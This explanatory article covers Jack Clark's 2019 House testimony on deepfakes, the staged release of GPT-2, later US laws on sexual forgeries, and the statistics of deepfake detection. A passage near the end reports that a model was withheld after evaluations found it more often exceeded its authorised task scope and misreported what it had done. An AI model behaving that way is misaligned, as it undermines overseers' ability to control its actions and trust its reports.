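# Jack Clark's 2019 testimony to Congress on deepfakes and trust in media

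## What Clark told Congress in June 2019

On 13 June 2019 the US House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence held a public hearing on deepfakes, which CNN described as Congress's first on the subject. Jack Clark, then policy director of the San Francisco artificial intelligence company OpenAI, was the first of four witnesses to speak. He told the committee that convincing fakes would keep getting easier to make and that few technical remedies would work alone. He said people should therefore learn to distrust digital media unless a reliable source vouches for it.

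Clark testified about synthetic media, which is video, images, audio or text that software makes or alters, usually with machine learning. In machine learning, a program picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A cheapfake misleads through ordinary editing, without machine learning. The word "deepfake" spread from a Reddit forum where, according to The Register's *'AI is not the cause, it's an accelerant'*, users swapped pornographic clips with the faces of Hollywood stars pasted over the performers'. Reddit closed the forum, but by then code and instructions were circulating freely.

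### The hearing and its witnesses

The hearing took place amid concern about a cheapfake of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. In May 2019 someone had slowed down footage of her so that she seemed to be drunkenly slurring her words, and the clip drew millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. YouTube deleted it, but Facebook left it up, labelling it false and slowing its spread after independent fact-checkers judged it fake. In the week of the hearing, two British artists working with an Israeli company, Canny AI, released a deepfake of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, boasting that he could control the future. They wanted to test whether Facebook would be as lenient with a fake of its boss, and Zuckerberg let the video stay up.

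Adam Schiff, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, was thinking about the 2020 presidential election. According to the hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), he recalled fearing during the 2016 campaign that Russian hackers would slip forged documents in among the real ones they had stolen. Machine learning made more kinds of forgery possible, and Schiff imagined a fake, state-backed video of a candidate taking a bribe, "leaked" audio of a conversation between two world leaders that never took place, and more false news stories written by software than journalists could check. Another member, Jim Himes, added that US intelligence agencies rely on their own video and photographs and might be fooled too.

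Clark was a policy official at OpenAI who had previously spent about eight years as a technology journalist, at *The Register* and later at Bloomberg. He also sat on the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford-led project that tracks AI progress. He testified alongside David Doermann, Danielle Citron and Clint Watts. Doermann, of the University at Buffalo, had until the previous year run the media forensics programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, had written on deepfakes with the legal scholar Bobby Chesney. Watts, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, specialised in influence operations.

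### The argument

Clark set out his reasoning most fully in his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019). He began by saying that powerful computing had become cheap, that anyone could rent it over the internet, and that software had become easier to use. Audio recording and photo editing had changed in the same way. Early systems were expensive and awkward, later ones were simple, and more people with bad intentions used them as prices fell. By 2019, a lone programmer could afford a desktop computer with a graphics card good enough to develop a deepfake system.

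Clark wrote that faking mostly means transposing data from one distribution, the overall pattern that a body of data follows, to another. Recordings of one person's voice, for example, share a pattern of pitch, timing and timbre, and a voice-cloning system shifts that person's words into the pattern of another speaker's voice. Putting a face onto another body works the same way, as does writing a paragraph in someone else's style. Software also creates things this way, and Clark saw the same techniques at work in the spoken output of translation systems, the analysis of health data, and the design of bridges and custom-fitted medical devices. Researchers would keep improving the techniques because they are useful, and forgers would be able to use the improvements.

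If Clark was right, a government cannot easily restrict the ability to make fakes without also restricting a good deal of ordinary science. His statement does not distinguish between the underlying methods and the products built with them, but the point holds better for the methods. A program for modelling voices has many uses, but a legislature could ban an app that only pastes faces into pornography without banning the method behind it.

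When Representative Rick Crawford suggested that deepfake tools would be available off the shelf "at some point", Clark replied that they already were. While preparing his testimony, he had searched online and found several free "Colab" notebooks, which are web pages that run code on Google's computers, for training deepfake systems in a browser. He found a larger number of free programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and some paid services, which he did not explore in detail because so much was free. He gave no counts and did not report how convincing the results were, so his search is evidence that anyone could get the tools, but not that anyone could use them well. Doermann partly addressed this at the hearing, saying that a high-school student with a gaming computer could download the software and data and train a system overnight.

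Clark blamed this spread partly on the habits of his own field. AI researchers publish their code by default because open code speeds up science, and in 2019 they had only begun to discuss when to hold something back. That year OpenAI tried an alternative with GPT-2, a program that generates text, releasing a small version first and larger ones later. Clark offered this as a prototype for the field but did not claim it would stop such technology from spreading.

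If the technology is hard to control, the effort has to go elsewhere. Clark suggested briefly, in a parenthesis, that much of the available control lies in the systems around the technology. For example, one way to stop criminals from using synthetic voices in telephone scams is to make phone numbers harder to spoof, which works whether or not anybody can tell a cloned voice from a real one.

The last step in Clark's argument was what he called an "uncomfortable truth": society would have to accept that digital media is "by-default untrustworthy" unless it comes with some sign of authenticity from a trustworthy source. That sign could come from technological tools, vetting by fact-checkers or news organisations, or both. This conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps alone. The fact that anyone can make a fake doesn't show how often people do, and someone who distrusts every clip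 will usually be distrusting a genuine one. Blanket suspicion also helps liars dismiss genuine recordings, a danger Schiff had raised in his opening remarks. The rule makes most sense as a precaution when a mistake would do serious harm and checking is easy, which it was not in 2019. Clark's case therefore depends heavily on someone building ways to authenticate media.

### An accelerant

In his spoken testimony, Clark also told the committee, "I don't think AI is the cause of this." He called it "an accelerant" to a problem that had existed for some time. People had always manipulated media, he said, but cheaper hardware and software with AI built in allowed a sudden jump in what an amateur could do with video or sound. The Pelosi clip supports his view that AI was not the cause, since it reached millions without any AI, and it implies that a policy aimed only at machine learning would have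 missed the most notorious fake of the season. The clip is weaker evidence that AI was accelerating the problem. Nobody at the June 2019 hearing could point to a deepfake that had done comparable political damage in the United States, and the acceleration Clark described was mostly a forecast.

Clark thought governments could have made this forecast themselves. The methods had been in open development for several years, so officials could have read the papers and code and tracked the rate of improvement. He returned to this point twice under questioning. Skilled groups in America, China and Europe could all build such systems, he said, which made them very challenging to contain but quite easy to monitor.

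Clark's remarks on the press were gloomier than anything in his prepared statement. When André Carson, a Democratic member, asked whether deepfakes would deepen distrust of journalists, Clark called the threat very severe and possibly under-reported. People who dislike a story already attack its author or the outlet, and synthetic media would make it trivial to fake evidence that the reporter was wrong. Fact-checking is slow and expensive, and fewer and fewer news organisations are doing well financially. Apart from a few small, trusted institutions, he did not expect newsrooms to take up verification unless somebody paid for it. This is a problem for his main argument, because vetting by news organisations was one of the two ways he hoped the public would learn what to believe.

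Schiff asked how many people who had watched the Pelosi video would discover that it was doctored. Clark said a tiny minority would, because corrections do not travel nearly as far as the original story and most people who watch a clip for amusement have no interest in whether it is true. He presented this as an assumption based on how news spreads and gave no figures for the Pelosi video. If he was right, a label shown alongside a clip is much more likely to reach its viewers than a correction issued three days later.

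### What Clark proposed

Clark sorted his remedies into technical, institutional and political ones. For the technical remedies, he wanted steady public funding for research into whether software that detects fakes can stay ahead of the software that makes them. He also wanted platforms to combine detectors with other evidence, such as signs that an uploading account is a bot. His institutional proposals were for companies. Platforms could confirm that a clip came unaltered from a phone's camera and mark everything else "information provenance unknown", editing software could log changes, and platforms and news organisations could privately share models for making and detecting fakes. He asked government for standard measurements of how good the fakes and the detectors are, public education about AI, and research competitions. He suspected that large-scale regulation would come later, and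 thought officials should concentrate for now on giving people better information.

Some of this echoed a survey in which Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had asked the AI community for suggestions. By the time he filed his testimony, he had 25 replies from people in industry, academia, journalism and other professions. Common themes included shared systems for authenticating images, video and audio, better tools for finding fakes in circulation, and watermarks, which are signals that generating tools build into their output for software to recognise later. Respondents also warned against regulating basic AI research. The replies show what some interested insiders were proposing in 2019, but they were not a representative sample, and Clark did not claim they were.

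### Who should answer for a fake

None of these proposals would make platforms legally responsible for what they carry, the question that divided the hearing. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely protects online services from liability for what their users post. Citron told the committee that courts had read the law so broadly that it protected even sites that encourage people to upload naked pictures of former partners. She proposed keeping the immunity but making it conditional. She and Benjamin Wittes had drafted an amendment that would protect a service from being treated as the speaker or publisher of its users' material only if it "engages in reasonable content moderation practices". A court would judge the platform's practices as a whole, not any single decision to remove or keep a post.

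Devin Nunes, the senior Republican, objected that everything would then depend on what "reasonable" meant and on the politics of whoever built the filters. Citron replied that courts judge reasonableness every day in negligence cases, and that she was not asking for filters. She said nobody could screen out deepfakes in advance. She wanted platforms to respond once someone had reported a harmful impersonation, and on that basis she thought they should have taken down the Pelosi video.

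That last opinion provoked Himes, a Democrat, who called it "one of the more scary things I have heard this morning." He distinguished a fake posted by Russian agents from the same fake in a satirical magazine, and said politicians "richly deserve" to be satirised. Citron did allow for satire. She thought Facebook was right to leave the Zuckerberg video up because it was a parody that contributed to a public argument, and she accepted that American constitutional law protects many falsehoods unless they cause a recognised harm such as defamation. Still, Himes had identified the main weakness in her amendment. It would not oblige a platform to delete any particular clip, but a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to delete doubtful ones, and a moderator with a few minutes to decide may not recognise a joke. Watts, who recalled *The Onion*'s doctored pictures of Joe Biden waxing a car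 in the White House driveway, preferred that platforms label fakes and send clips for human review when they began to spread fast.

Clark entered the dispute when Peter Welch, another Democrat, asked each witness whether the law should treat platforms as publishers with a duty of care. Clark compared this to whack-a-mole, saying that people very quickly build new platforms to evade the rules on old ones. He said it was "very difficult to contemplate controlling speech in this way" because the habits of a whole culture had changed. He preferred authenticating content and users, and holding users accountable for certain kinds of posts. Welch then asked who would be liable for a fake video that ruined a company's initial public offering. Clark deferred to "the lawyer", Citron, who said the creator would be liable, provided the platform had behaved reasonably.

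The evasion argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Pelosi clip found its millions of viewers on Facebook, and a rule that bound only the largest services would still have covered most of them. The argument is stronger for groups that don't want a mass audience and will happily move to an obscure site. Clark's alternative of holding users responsible is also difficult. As Citron had explained in her opening statement, someone must first identify the user and then bring them before a court with jurisdiction over them. Authentication would help identify users, but it would not help bring a forger in another country to court. Clark and Citron perhaps disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Citron had just said she did not want to treat platforms as publishers, which was the idea Clark had been asked to judge, and in her answer about the flotation she included his idea of authenticating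 users among the reasonable practices a platform might adopt.

### Sexual deepfakes

Citron's main evidence was the harassment of Rana Ayyub, a kind of harm that Clark left out. Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who writes about government corruption and the persecution of religious minorities, published a provocative article in April 2018. People who wanted to punish her put her face into a pornographic video, which spread over social media and WhatsApp and, Ayyub told Citron, reached millions of phones. Others then circulated her home address and suggested she was available for sex, and she received rape threats. Ayyub could not work and largely withdrew from the internet for several months.

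Clark's written statement does not mention sexual deepfakes, and he did not bring them up at the hearing, although deepfakes began in pornography. His examples were propaganda, political destabilisation, impersonation and telephone fraud, all of which work by deceiving an audience. The omission matters because his central remedy also depends on the audience. Presuming that a video is fake protects a viewer from a false belief about a politician, but it does much less for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a pornographic video of her, since much of the humiliation remains when everyone knows the video is false. She objects that she never consented to it, and she needs it removed. Citron told the committee that when such a video tops the search results for someone's name, it becomes their CV.

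In 2019 US law offered little recourse to a victim like Ayyub. Congressman Denny Heck asked whether the attack on her would have been a crime in America. Citron answered that it might have been cyberstalking, but that offence requires repeated conduct by the same person, and each member of the mob that attacked Ayyub did only one thing. Whoever made the video would probably have escaped prosecution.

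Congress changed that with the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The law, in force since 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish online a "digital forgery", which it defines as a computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from an authentic one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threats to publish are also crimes. A single publication is enough, which removes the obstacle Citron had described to Heck. The definition does not cover a crude forgery that nobody could mistake for a photograph, however degrading it is.

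The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part. It began enforcement in May 2026, after writing to fifteen companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline, and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). In September it was still urging victims to report platforms that miss the 48-hour limit (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

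Prosecutors have used the Act's criminal provisions against both individuals and websites. In April 2026 a man in Columbus, Ohio, who had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, among other offences. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, it was the first conviction under the Act (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). In June the government seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, that carried hundreds of thousands of sexual forgeries of well-known women (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). Italian police had reported the site, and French police, working partly from American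 evidence, made an arrest in Nice. Such cooperation partly addresses the worry about foreign forgers that several members raised in 2019, at least where the other government is willing.

The law has faced Himes's objection too. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that such imagery does serious and gendered harm but still calls the statute "a weapon of mass censorship". The removal rules partly support that charge, because all the legal pressure they put on platforms is to delete. A platform has two days to act on a statement of good-faith belief. It risks an FTC case if it wrongly refuses, and the Act protects it from claims over material it removes in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful.

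Victims still have no federal right to sue the people who make sexual forgeries of them. The DEFIANCE Act would create one, with damages starting at $150,000. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that it was stalled in the House that November. Both measures leave Section 230's civil immunity intact, as Bloomberg Government's *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns* notes approvingly. Congress has thus adopted Citron's idea that platforms must act on a report, but only for intimate images. Otherwise, it has held the user who posts responsible, as Clark wanted.

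## Staged release of GPT-2 and the dispute over publication norms

On 14 February 2019, four months before the hearing, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the text generator whose gradual release Clark offered Congress as a prototype. GPT-2 was a language model, trained only to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. The training text came from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI chose from those that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

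A program that predicts one word can write a whole page by adding its guess to the text and guessing again, and it tends to continue in the style of the opening. This tendency worried OpenAI. Clark told the committee that an opening in the style of a news report made the model more likely to produce something like a news article, while a fictional opening could yield something like a children's story. The language of online forums also worked as a cue. He feared false news, imitations of people who had written a lot online, and "troll-grade propaganda" for social networks. He conceded in a footnote that this control over the output was still fairly light. OpenAI reported in its announcement that about half the samples were reasonable for familiar subjects such as Brexit, and fewer for technical ones. The model sometimes described fires burning under water.

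### Two ways of holding back

In February OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and a version of the model about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. In May it released a larger version and began to call the approach "staged release".

| 2019 | Event | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February | First release | 124 million |
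| May | Second release | 355 million |
| 13 June | Clark testifies | |
| August | Third release | 774 million |
| November | Full model | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models. Clark's testimony presents staged release as the plan from the start, but the February announcement refused to release the larger models and set a date to review that decision, with no schedule for further releases. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the May release as a change of stance. OpenAI went on to recommend staged release to other laboratories.

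OpenAI's second device was a set of partnerships, in which it shared the larger models privately with researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), which Clark co-wrote, gives the standard terms. Partners could not use the model commercially and had to report every four weeks. They also had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Such terms make sense when a developer thinks its model is dangerous, but they let OpenAI veto some of the research that outsiders would use to judge the danger. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board choose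 who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it for sharing unflattering results.

Clark acknowledged that it was unclear "how to systematically generate evidence about the nature of this threat" or how to weigh the threat against the model's usefulness to science. OpenAI acted cautiously on an intuition, hoping that evidence would emerge in the extra time.

### The argument over the decision

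OpenAI said in February that some researchers were already technically able to copy GPT-2, and that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time for discussion. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI's position from outside the company, arguing that fake media was easier to generate than ever and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

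The other argument for waiting was that it would set a precedent. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right for GPT-2, but believed that AI researchers would eventually need rules about publication, as biotechnology and computer security already had. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. It is sensible to practise while mistakes would do little harm, but there is also less reason to withhold a model when it is safer.

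This argument persuaded at least one person who could have undercut OpenAI. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model and announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release it on 1 July 2019 unless someone convinced him not to. After talking with other researchers, he kept it private. The model had turned out weaker than GPT-2, but he wrote in *Addendum* that releasing it would still undermine his message.

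Many researchers were unconvinced that OpenAI should withhold the full model. François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, called the affair a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, thought withholding the model would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious groups, who could work from the ideas OpenAI had already published.

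Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the most developed case for open-sourcing GPT-2 in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that secrecy makes sense for weapons, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that tools of deception lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. He contrasted Stalin, who could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, with Photoshop, which did little damage because everyone had heard of it. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to abuse, noting that its showcase story about unicorns gave the animals one horn and then four. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

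Zhang and Clark both wanted the public to become more sceptical, but they disagreed about whether releasing the model would help. The press coverage counts slightly against Zhang's position, since OpenAI's refusal attracted a flurry of attention that an ordinary release might not have. His point about open science is harder to answer, because other researchers could not fully check OpenAI's results without the model.

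In August, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, published a replica of the full model. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how the team adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data by collecting pages linked from Reddit. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the text collections they tried. They estimated that it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. Replication was therefore easy for people with access to a large computing grant, a much bigger group than OpenAI's partners but still a limited one.

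The students argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models, and Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI had partly addressed this objection in May by publishing about 250,000 samples of output from each model for researchers to study. In early 2023, the students' training data was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

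### What OpenAI and its partners found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, the model continued a real *New York Times* article, and a person chose the three or four most readable of 20 attempts. Readers found the chosen stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% of the time for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the real article. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It released the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement.

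The second study, in October, removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined score, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two could have been due to chance. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

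OpenAI cited the full model's small gain in credibility over the third release, which was already public, as a reason to release the full model in November. The larger jump in credibility came between the second and third releases, and OpenAI had already made the third when the October survey measured that jump. A developer who asks only what each model adds to the previous one can get to a very capable model through steps that each look small. The survey also covered a single news story and gave no score for a genuine article, so it ranks the models without showing how often any of them would fool a newspaper reader.

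OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate at telling the full model's text from human writing, in a test split evenly between the two. The company thought this was too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A simpler detector scored 88% on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%.

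Researchers at the Middlebury Institute studied extremist propaganda by further training copies of GPT-2 on four collections of writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist). They then compared the vocabulary and topics of the output with those of the original texts. Apart from a few lapses, the output matched the ideology of the training text. This showed that a group with some technical skill could produce such text, but not that any group was trying to.

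OpenAI looked for misuse by watching public forums with a history of disinformation and organised hatred. It found people with little understanding of machine learning discussing how they might misuse GPT-2, but no malicious code that worked. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the media attention that followed the February announcement, which suggests that publicity about withholding the model attracted some of the interest that withholding it was meant to avoid. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models, and acknowledged that they could not easily see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing.

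### Did the delay reduce harm?

Staging the release of GPT-2 probably did not reduce misuse by much. From August anyone could download a smaller version that readers found almost as credible as the full one, and OpenAI saw no one put it to serious malicious use. People who ignored that model would probably have ignored the full one in February, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that staging worked. The delay was also short for anyone determined, because the Brown replica appeared about six months after the announcement, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had since released larger models, and said it was finishing the staged release to give the field a complete test case.

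Clark came to a similar view. In *Import AI 375*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, he wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less effect than he had expected. OpenAI had imagined what a malicious version of itself might do, but few organisations had its skills. Abuse spread once simple interfaces let ordinary people use the technology. The most disruptive result was cheap, low-grade writing that people published to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. He also thought OpenAI had made claims, such as the one about impersonation, without running experiments to support them.

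He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and he gave Grover, the Brown replica and Salesforce's CTRL as examples. This is hard to test, and Grover is a poor example because its makers also held back their larger models at first. In 2019 OpenAI cited Grover as evidence that other laboratories were adopting staged release.

Clark's argument about cost is stronger. He estimated that training GPT-2 had cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and would cost about $500 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast. The falling price is a good reason not to expect a given capability to stay scarce for years, but it is weaker evidence about whether a developer can usefully withhold its newest model for a few months.

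The experience also changed his views on regulation. In 2019 he suspected that large-scale regulation would eventually come. By 2024 he was wary of licences for AI developers, barriers to openly released models and a worldwide halt to development, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still favoured government measurement of AI, and he accepted that significant regulation might prove necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected. By then he had co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer that would be subject to such rules, so he had a stake in the question as well as experience of it.

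### What became of the precedent

In August 2019, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for other projects. For several years, most projects did not follow that precedent. Companies instead tested models before launch, added safeguards and then released them, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online service, so customers could use the model without having a copy. Developers who did plan to release a model in stages could lose control of the timetable. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and someone leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

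A developer again withheld a model from general release in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. In one test using flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that calling a model too dangerous was a great way to create buzz, but he judged the restriction necessary.

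Anthropic had the evidence that Clark had lacked in 2019, and its delay had a clearer purpose. A software company that learns of a flaw can fix it before attackers find it, but readers had no comparable way to prepare during the nine months before the full GPT-2 came out. The Mythos release resembles the 2019 partnerships more than the staged series of models. It is also directly linked to GPT-2, because three of the seven people who signed the February 2019 announcement, Clark and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. They had tried limiting a release before, but that does not prove that GPT-2 caused the later decision, which Mythos's abilities might have prompted anyway.

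By September 2026 Anthropic had begun releasing one model with two sets of safeguards. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes a public version, Claude Fable 5.1, which declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models, and Mythos 5.1, which relaxes those limits for vetted organisations. OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed the release in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. In September OpenAI gave the model first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, but kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for trusted testers. Both companies now stage access by user and type of request, rather than by model size as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

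On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within the scope of its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. With GPT-2, the worry was what users would do with the model, so it made sense to take time to study them. A model that exceeds its instructions is a risk even when the people using it are careful, including its own developer. That summer, OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, and had held back certain larger training runs for longer while it tightened the safety requirements.

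## Whether detection and provenance records can identify fakes

If people are to distrust unverified media, they need a way to verify it. Clark's written statement left open the main technical question of whether a detector, which he called a discriminator, could have a lasting edge over the systems that generate fakes. He noted that progress in detection can also improve the fakes. A forger with a good detector can find out what gives a fake away and train the generator to avoid it.

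### The contest between generator and detector

Some generators learn by competing against a detector. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced one such method, generative adversarial networks (GANs), in 2014. A GAN trains two programs together. The generator makes images, and the discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them.

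Let p_real(x) be how probable an image is among real images, and p_fake(x) how probable it is among the generator's. For each image, the discriminator's training pushes D(x) towards the value that maximises

p_real(x) log D(x) + p_fake(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the ideal detector:

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x)).

An image four times as probable among real images as among fakes therefore scores 0.8. As the generator improves, p_fake moves closer to p_real, and when the two are equal for every image, the score is always 0.5. The best possible detector is then no better than a coin toss, because nothing in an image is evidence of whether it is real or fake.

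Real generators have not reached that limit and still leave traces, such as odd patterns in an image's fine detail. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) report in *VendorBench-100* that GANs, the diffusion models that have largely replaced them, and face-swapping programs each leave a different statistical fingerprint. A detector tuned to one method may therefore miss fakes made with the others.

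A detector that barely beats chance on one clip can be accurate when its results on many clips are combined. Suppose it is right 55% of the time and an account has posted 101 clips, either all real or all fake. If the detector's errors are independent, a majority vote over the clips is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 clips, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. More clips do not help if real and fake clips have exactly the same distribution, and there are no results to combine if a forger posts only one clip.

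Evidence from outside the clip can help even when the fake is perfect. The clip may come from a bot account, for example, and Clark expected several systems to be harder to fool than one. Combining signals is a better answer to the mathematical limit on detection than hoping for a better detector, but it is incomplete because forgers can fake the surrounding evidence too. Doermann told the House Intelligence Committee that the fear of an adversary inventing a whole event had kept him up at night when he started MediFor, his programme at DARPA. He imagined pictures from several angles, video that appeared to come from different devices, and matching text.

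### Rare fakes and false alarms

When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine uploads than fake ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine uploads. It would flag 95 fakes and 4,995 genuine uploads. Fewer than 2% of the flagged uploads would be fake, and a platform that deleted everything flagged would remove about 53 genuine uploads for every fake.

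The same detector is much more useful on a smaller group of clips that are more likely to be fake. If users report 1,000 clips and 100 of them are fake, the detector catches 95 fakes and wrongly flags 45 real clips, so about two-thirds of the clips it flags are fake. This is a reason to follow Clark's advice and combine signals. False alarms are also a good reason to want very high accuracy, as OpenAI did for a detector of GPT-2's text.

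### Detectors outside the laboratory

In 2019 Doermann said that "point solutions" could reliably identify deepfakes made by particular programs. He thought they worked only because forgers had concentrated on fooling viewers and had not yet tried to hide the traces their programs left. With the right hardware, he could judge a single video with high confidence in 15 or 20 minutes. That would suit a newspaper with one suspicious clip, but the 5,090 alarms in the example would take more than 1,270 hours of processing even at 15 minutes each. He also warned that simple compression could destroy the traces, and described the contest between forgers and detectors as a race that might never end.

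Facebook and its partners ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which finished in 2020. More than 2,000 entrants trained detectors on a large collection of clips featuring paid actors. The best model on the public test videos was right about 83% of the time. On a hidden set of 10,000 videos, no entry did better than about 65%.

Later researchers found a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar fakes. Many report a measure called AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one detector that scores about 0.99 on controlled collections and about 0.8 on WildDeepfake, a set of clips from the internet.

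*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from media that people flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service for journalists and later the public. The test contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. For each kind of media, the table gives the results of the best open-source detector and the best commercial one.

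| Media | Open-source AUC on earlier tests | Open-source AUC on 2024 media | Commercial AUC on 2024 media | Commercial accuracy on 2024 media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |

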